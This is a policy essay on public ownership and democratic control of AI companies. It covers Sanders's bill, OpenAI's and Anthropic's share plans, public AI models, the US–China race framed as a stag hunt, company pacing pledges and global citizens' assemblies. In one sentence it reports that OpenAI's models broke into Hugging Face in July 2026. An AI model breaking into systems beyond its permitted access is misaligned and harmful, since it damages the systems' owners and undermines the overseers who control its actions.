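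Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and this conflicts with the payments. If the commission delayed new models and AI companies lost a fifth of their value, a 5% payout would fall by about $200 a person. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who relied on the payments would still receive less.

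The bill also would not guarantee any payment, because Congress would have to approve the spending each year. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and has over $89 billion, pays a dividend to nearly every resident, but legislators decide the amount each year. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the governor could cut the dividend.

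### Plans that share money but not control

In early 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later discussed giving the US government 5% of the company if other leading AI developers did the same, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $124 per American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6 a year.

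President Trump liked the idea and said in June that the public could become "a partner". But the talks were at an early stage, nobody knew whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress. No deal has followed. Sanders, who also met Altman, told reporters that the public needs more than money and should have "the ability to stand up and say no".

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline that it hasn't published. If Anthropic's value reached three times the baseline, the stake could reach 13% if each 50% rise is measured from the baseline, but only 9% if each is measured from the previous step.

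Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at prices that valued the company at $2.01 trillion, so the 5% stake it plans to commit to a public benefit fund is worth about $100 billion. That is more than twice what OpenAI's 5% was worth in the summer. The fund might pay charities or give money directly to people who lose their jobs to AI. According to Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the fund, the founders' promises to give away 80% of their own equity and a programme that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

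Anthropic's planned fund could do a lot of good, but the public would have no say in it. Anthropic would own the fund as a limited liability company, which, unlike a charitable foundation, doesn't have to publish tax returns or pay out a minimum amount each year. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". The fund's shares wouldn't give outsiders votes either, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement showed an intention to act later "rather than an act now", according to Boston 25 News. Musk thought Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public.

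Anthropic's main protection for its public mission is a trust that elects four of its seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether a new model needed more testing.

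A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the company restructured in 2025. But citizens don't choose the foundation's board, so the foundation is no more accountable to them than Anthropic's trust is.

| Plan | Stake | Approximate value | Who votes the shares | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | 50% of each large AI company | $7 trillion | Seven commissioners | Not passed, expires in January 2027 |
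| Altman's suggestion | 5% of each leading developer | $43 billion from OpenAI | Undecided | No deal |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, could grow | $100 billion | Nobody outside Anthropic | Rules for running the fund still to come |
| US stake in Intel | 9.9% | $41 billion | The government, which usually follows Intel's board | Held since August 2025 |

### What the government already owns

The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. They include chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms. The largest stake is in Intel, which sold the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint.

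Even after that fall, the government's gain comes to about $94 for each American, but no law specifies how they would receive it. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". The government also got little control over Intel, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters.

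The government's stake in U.S. Steel gives it much more control than a tenth of a company's ordinary stock would. As a condition of a Japanese takeover in 2025, the government received a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop work at a mill in Illinois after the commerce secretary objected.

A golden share in an AI company could let the public veto the release of a model that failed a safety test, without the public having to take half the company. But it matters who holds the share. U.S. Steel's charter gives most of its golden share's powers to Donald Trump by name for as long as he is president, and Congress had no vote on the arrangement.

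Trump also said in November that he would have "loved" the government to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, are expected to investigate the government's stakes.

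### Can a government own companies that it regulates?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". He points out that the government regulates AI companies, buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. The Sanders bill would extend this conflict of interest to voters, because a safety rule that made AI companies less valuable would also shrink everyone's payments. Some people who would otherwise support the rule might therefore oppose it.

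A government that owns no shares in AI companies still has a conflict of interest, because the companies pay taxes and their owners spend heavily on elections. Norway shows that a state can regulate a company it mostly owns. It holds 67% of the oil company Equinor, taxes oil profits at 78% and keeps its role as owner separate from its role as regulator. But Norway still approves new drilling while urging the world to cut emissions, and its oil income probably makes that easier to justify.

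The other worry is that AI companies could use a public stake as protection. Ethan Zuckerman argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that a fund might shield them from regulation and competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* notes that a government that owned part of OpenAI might also be more likely to rescue it. The Sanders bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but a future Congress could still pay for them with other money.

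American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, is more concerned that one owner would have half of every competitor. Suppose a price cut would raise OpenAI's profit by $10 million and lower its competitors' profits by $12 million. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the cut. The fund, with half of each company, would gain $5 million and lose $6 million, so it would be better off without it. Some economists have found that airline tickets cost more on routes where the same investors own large stakes in competing airlines, although others dispute this.

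To prevent this, the commission may not use its votes in a way that coordinates how competing companies behave. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this clause when all of the fund's representatives have the same goals. A bigger problem is that obeying the clause could make AI less safe. An owner of half of every AI company could get them all to test their models properly at the same time, so that none would lose customers to a competitor that rushed. The clause would probably forbid that too, since delaying releases reduces competition. Congress would need to add an exception for safety, with a court or the Federal Trade Commission checking that the companies didn't use it to fix prices.

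Trump's deals somewhat support the critics' fear that politicians would interfere in companies. He called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before the company agreed to sell the government a stake. The Sanders bill has better safeguards. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, and no more than four could belong to the same party. A president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

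But these safeguards have gaps. The president would choose every commissioner from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the minority party would have no list. All seven would serve unstaggered five-year terms, so one president and a friendly Congress could replace almost the whole commission at once. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let Trump remove members of other independent agencies while they sued, even though similar wording protected their jobs. Staggered terms and a list from the minority party would be easy improvements.

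Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defend public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They agree that the public had too little say in Trump's deals, but see this as a reason to make ownership more democratic. They point out that many other countries own shares in major companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, which they say has helped limit the offshoring of jobs.

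The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes in Volkswagen, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on its supervisory board. In 2024 the state and the unions helped to stop the company from closing German factories. But the state's directors didn't prevent Volkswagen from fitting about 11 million cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which US regulators exposed in 2015. Politicians on a board notice when a factory in their region is about to close, but they can easily miss something the company's engineers have hidden. An AI model's dangerous abilities are similarly easy to miss, so a public shareholder would still need regulators who can test the models.

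Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a weaker precedent for Sanders's plan than it looks. It manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per Norwegian, but spreads it across thousands of companies and usually owns only a few percent of each. It voted against Musk's trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla in November 2025, but the package passed with more than 75% of the vote. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy also reports DeHaven's point that Norway and Alaska built their funds with income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's plan would instead take shares from private investors, including ordinary people with pensions. Most of the cost would still fall on the rich, because they own most of the shares.

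### Full nationalisation

Sanders would leave half of each company in private hands, but a government could take over AI companies completely or merge them into one national project. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that it wouldn't leave a technology with so much military value to start-ups.

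Taking over AI companies would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone were worth about $2.9 trillion at the valuations above, roughly two fifths of annual federal spending. Presidents also can't simply order a takeover. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to stop a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. The Sanders bill tries to avoid these problems by having Congress impose a tax, but opponents would argue in court that a tax of half a company's shares is really a seizure.

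The main advantage of a single national project is that American companies would not have to rush to beat each other. But whoever ran the government would also control the most capable AI, which is close to the first route to a coup described in Forethought's research. If the government had owned Anthropic in early 2026, nobody outside the government could have refused the Department of Defense's demands. Nationalisation would probably concentrate power further unless Congress first set firm limits on how the government may use AI.

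### What public AI has built so far

Public AI avoids most of these arguments because it doesn't require taking anything from a private company. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, told Mother Jones that the aim is less to capture the revenue of big AI companies than to make sure they aren't "the only players in town".

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building public AI. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They also published the training code and the methods for recreating the training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their own models. The developers excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it. They trained the model on text in more than 1,000 languages,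 and about 40% of it was not in English.

Training the larger version of Apertus would cost about $9 million at the same rough prices, not counting staff or failed experiments. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight on each token, which is a word or piece of a word. This version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about an eightieth of what Grok 4 used.

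Apertus was well behind the best private models when it was released. On tests of general language understanding, it was about as good as Llama 3.1, a Meta model of the same size from July 2024, but it was weaker at maths and programming. Meta had already been giving Llama 3.1 away for more than a year. The developers of Apertus had less computing power and stricter rules about data, so the result is respectable, but few people would choose it over ChatGPT to write software.

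A model also needs computers to run on. The non-profit project Public AI lets people use Apertus and other publicly funded models for free, and has relied largely on computing time donated by its partners. One of these models comes from AI Singapore, a government programme that adapted a Google model for South-East Asian languages. Adapting a company's model is a cheap way to get a good one, but it works only as long as companies such as Google keep publishing theirs.

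Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations, began at a summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years. It has since announced AIPotluck, a project that brings together developers of open-source AI so that the public can use and change every part of the system. Current AI isn't trying to fund a frontier model and couldn't pay for one, since its initial $400 million would have covered only a little over half the computing for Grok 4.

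Governments have spent more on the computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million, and Europe's JUPITER, in Germany, cost about €500 million. The table shows how long each would take to repeat Grok 4's training run if it did nothing else.

| Computer | Chips, roughly equal to H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 7 years |
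| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 20 months |
| Amazon's largest site for Anthropic | 700,000 | 3 weeks |

The public machines also have to serve scientists in other fields, such as climate and medicine. The European Union plans AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which would narrow the gap with private AI companies if those companies weren't going to keep growing. In the United States, a federal pilot programme has given researchers computing time since 2024. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but legislators still have to fund it.

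### Would a public alternative restrain the large firms?

A public competitor can discipline private companies if enough people could switch to it. In 2020, Brazil's central bank launched Pix, a payment system that is free for individuals, and most Brazilian adults now use it. Banks and card companies lost fees as a result. It helped that the central bank also regulated the banks and made the large ones offer Pix.

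AI is a harder market to enter this way. A payment system works for years once built, but a frontier model is out of date within months. Companies also give away basic versions of their chatbots, so a weaker free public chatbot puts little pressure on their prices. If the computing used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a government that paid $700 million to match the leaders once could have to pay far more to do it again two years later.

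Public AI can be useful without being the best. A hospital doesn't need a model that can prove new theorems to summarise patients' letters, and it may prefer one that runs on its own computers and that no company can withdraw. A city could switch to a public model if its supplier raised prices or changed its terms. Schools could use one to build a tutor that withholds answers, which might not sell well but would probably teach better. A public model's developers would also have no adverts to sell, and so little reason to keep users talking.

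Building public models wouldn't restrain the companies that build the most dangerous ones. If OpenAI releases a model that helps people break into hospitals, a safe public alternative such as Switzerland's Apertus doesn't protect the hospitals. Public models can also carry risks, because developers can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. That is a small problem with Apertus, which isn't capable enough to be very dangerous, but it would be a serious one if a public lab caught up with the leading companies and kept publishing everything.

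Public AI doesn't automatically give the public authority either. The researchers who built Apertus trained it to follow a charter based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, but voters didn't write or approve the charter. A public lab could let citizens make such decisions more easily than a private one, since it has no shareholders to satisfy. For example, a citizens' assembly could choose which languages and public services the next model should prioritise.

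Cavello thinks that relying on a share of the companies would be "sort of accepting defeat" on regulation, and proposes that data centres set aside 20% of their capacity for public uses. At Amazon's largest site for Anthropic, that would be about 140,000 chips, nearly six times as many as JUPITER has and enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months. Many states already exempt data centre equipment from sales tax and could demand computing time in return. A state that did this alone might lose the project to its neighbour, so several states would have to agree on the same terms or Congress would have to set them.

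## Can a country control its AI companies while others race?

American voters could regulate or even nationalise OpenAI without slowing down any company in Beijing. Opponents of strict rules often say that a democracy that restrains its own AI companies will lose its lead to rivals, above all China.

The country with the best AI systems could gain power over others as well as profits, because AI can already break into computers and better systems may help to design weapons. If Americans slowed their companies down and China overtook them, they could end up with less say over AI than they have now, because Congress can pass laws about OpenAI but Americans can't vote out the Chinese government. Anthropic, which has published two scenarios for 2028, likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms.

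The United States has some room to slow down. It holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If China's capacity grew as fast as frontier training runs have, fivefold a year, it would reach today's American level in about a year. The real lead could be shorter, because American companies split their chips between competing models, and Chinese companies can copy published methods or steal a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a slowdown among companies in democracies can't go further than America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

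But many of the rules that voters might want would not reduce that lead. A Chinese lab gains nothing when Washington state stops companion apps from sending teenagers pleading messages, or when Ohio makes data centres pay for the power they reserve. China has also required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, and in December 2025 it proposed rules against emotional dependence on companion chatbots. The objection mainly applies to limits on how capable models become and how quickly, such as the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

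### Is the race a stag hunt?

Hélène Landemore, who wants a global deliberation on AI, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think rivals could slow down together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang 2026), they distinguish the race between companies from the race between countries. American companies and officials use the race between countries as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending it would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

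Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player who trusts the others. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. The table shows what one of two countries gains when each chooses between racing and pacing, which means limiting how fast its models improve.

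| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A country should therefore pace if it is 90% sure its rival will, but race if it is only 50% sure, even though both countries would prefer to pace together.

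A country with a comfortable lead can pace with less assurance that its rival will too. If pacing while the rival races is worth 1 instead of 0, because the rival needs a long time to catch up, the country should pace once *p*, the probability that the rival also paces, reaches one half.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from pacing. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two companies that both skip safety tests. Proof from inspectors that the rival was pacing would make no difference, because a country would still do better by racing.

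Which game fits depends largely on how dangerous the leader's own AI would be. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Suppose that winning alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. Winning alone is then worth less than 4 on average only if the chance of losing control is above 20%. According to The Korea Times, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, has put the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. With these invented payoffs, somebody who accepted Hinton's estimate might still want to race.

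The governments seem less worried than Hinton. Eunews reports that President Trump dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated, so he is probably playing the second game. Better evidence about the danger might therefore do more to end the race than better inspections, because it could change what a government thinks it would win.

### What the companies have done so far

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to step in. Fortune (2026) reported that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees have called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

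On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge within hours.

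Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but would barely slow the race, because companies use their best unreleased models to build the next ones.

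The US government declined to enforce a slowdown among AI companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own, and the agreement that six of them signed with Trump later that month was voluntary.

Anthropic went furthest. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and trains sensitive models on isolated computers that are harder to steal from. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but smaller-scale research has continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The security work could help the United States keep its lead, since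 a stolen model would save a Chinese lab the cost of training one.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

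Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one uncertain forecasting model, but four months is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

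Amodei and the forecaster Lifland disagree about how much time the world needs to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. If Lifland is right, no country can make AI safe by controlling only its own companies.

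### Who could check a slowdown?

Outsiders never saw the original start date for Anthropic's training run and won't see the new one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The company alone also decides when its security is good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. But rivals have no way to check Anthropic's promise, so they can't plan around it.

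The evaluators who were supposed to solve this problem have had less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding access partly to protect their intellectual property. A Chinese company would have a much stronger reason to keep out inspectors it suspected of working for the Americans.

A country can hardly hide a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A small team could find a better training method without using many chips, so an agreement on large training runs would be easier to enforce than one on research.

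Landemore and Tang add that evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the company being evaluated invites them and sets the danger thresholds they apply. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set such thresholds, but they have no common benchmark. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a second kind of assurance: a global citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and governments, to serve as a witness that every side can believe.

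An assembly could choose the limits that inspectors check and question the inspectors in public, but its members couldn't detect a secret training run themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union managed without an assembly when, under a treaty signed in 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. AI research is harder to track than missiles, but inspectors whom both sides accept are still a more urgent need than an assembly. An assembly would help most in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because no single government has a special claim to decide that for everyone else.

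### One Project's Global AI Assembly

One Project also wants the rules to be enforceable. Under its plan for a Global AI Assembly (GAIA), citizens' assemblies would set global limits and experts would turn them into standards. The plan is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. Towns and cities would still decide local matters such as data centres.

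Existing governments would do most of the enforcing. One Project notes that frontier AI needs advanced chips and that a few democratic states control the supply chain, so they could withhold chips from companies that broke the rules. China would not have to join. In the game above, losing access to chips would make racing alone less attractive. If it cut the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt again.

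The biggest difficulty is that the United States already has most of the chips. To enforce GAIA's rules against OpenAI, Washington would have to punish its own leading company on behalf of an international body. Cutting off a company's chip supply would also work slowly, because the company could keep using the chips it had. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because its inspections mainly stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and have not limited the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals.

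Chip controls can also damage the trust that countries need in a stag hunt. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party catch up. American officials therefore value the controls as a way to win. Eunews reports that China's foreign ministry, partly in response to Amodei's call for more chip restrictions, warned at a September 2026 briefing that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. China's leaders would probably see an assembly that relied on the same restrictions as a tool of American policy.

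### The global bodies that already exist

Organisers have already run one global citizens' assembly, on climate change in 2021. They drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and asked community organisations there to list possible members. A second lottery chose 100 members who were roughly representative of the world's population. The members published an interim statement just before the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but their final declaration came out five weeks after the summit ended. No government had promised to act on the declaration, which endorsed the Paris climate agreement and called for severe environmental destruction to become an international crime.

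A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that the assembly planned to start discussing AI in early 2026. Its named backers do not include the United States or China, which together have about 90% of the world's AI compute.

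The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. The Global Citizens' Assembly and about 30 other organisations, mostly charities and university centres, support it. In July 2026 the campaign sent the UN recommendations for including citizens, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

The UN has official standing but no citizens' panel. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, with 40 researchers, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 member states have a seat. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva the following week. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, hopes that the panel will supply evidence and the Dialogue will turn it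 into direction for policymakers. She compares this with the founding of the UN's aviation agency in 1944, which replaced a patchwork of national rules. But airlines needed common rules to fly abroad, whereas a company can build a frontier model without help from other countries, except for the chips.

| Body | Who takes part | Progress by late 2026 | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate | 100 people chosen by lottery | Declaration in 2021 | No |
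| Citizens' Track on AI | About 30 organisations | Recommendations to the UN, toolkit in design | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers | First assessment | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 governments | First meeting | No |
| GAIA | Citizens' assemblies and experts | Proposal only | Yes, if governments enforce its rules |

### Would China take part, and would anyone obey?

A lottery that represented the world's population would give about 17 of every 100 seats to people in China and four to Americans. The Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government, even in a secret vote, because it could question them when they got home. Local groups would also need official permission to recruit them. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust the result if the organisers left China out, and Washington wouldn't trust it if Chinese officials chose the Chinese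 members.

Landemore has also suggested starting with a consultation through popular chatbots, which would be much faster. But Anthropic bans access to its models from China, so a consultation that used Claude would miss people there, about a sixth of humanity. The organisers would need Chinese companies to ask their own users the same questions, and some way to check that nobody had altered the answers.

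Funding is another threat to the assembly's independence. If AI companies paid for it, they would be funding a check on themselves. Landemore wants the UN to convene the assembly, but the UN gets about 42% of its regular budget from the United States and China, the two governments that the assembly most needs to be independent of. A fund that many small contributors paid into several years in advance would be safer.

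Landemore argues that a country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, chip supplies and some of its diplomatic credibility. She also concedes that many signatories of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights violate it daily. France adopted only a fifth of its climate convention's proposals unchanged, even though its president had called the convention. A global assembly would have no voters to punish a government that ignored it, so the threat to withhold chips would matter far more than reputational damage. That threat is weakest against the United States.

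Any binding limit would therefore have to come from an agreement between governments, and an assembly could at most help set its terms. The United States and China have made small agreements. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement required much sacrifice, because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. A limit on training would require both governments to give up something they want, and the United States would give up more because it is ahead.
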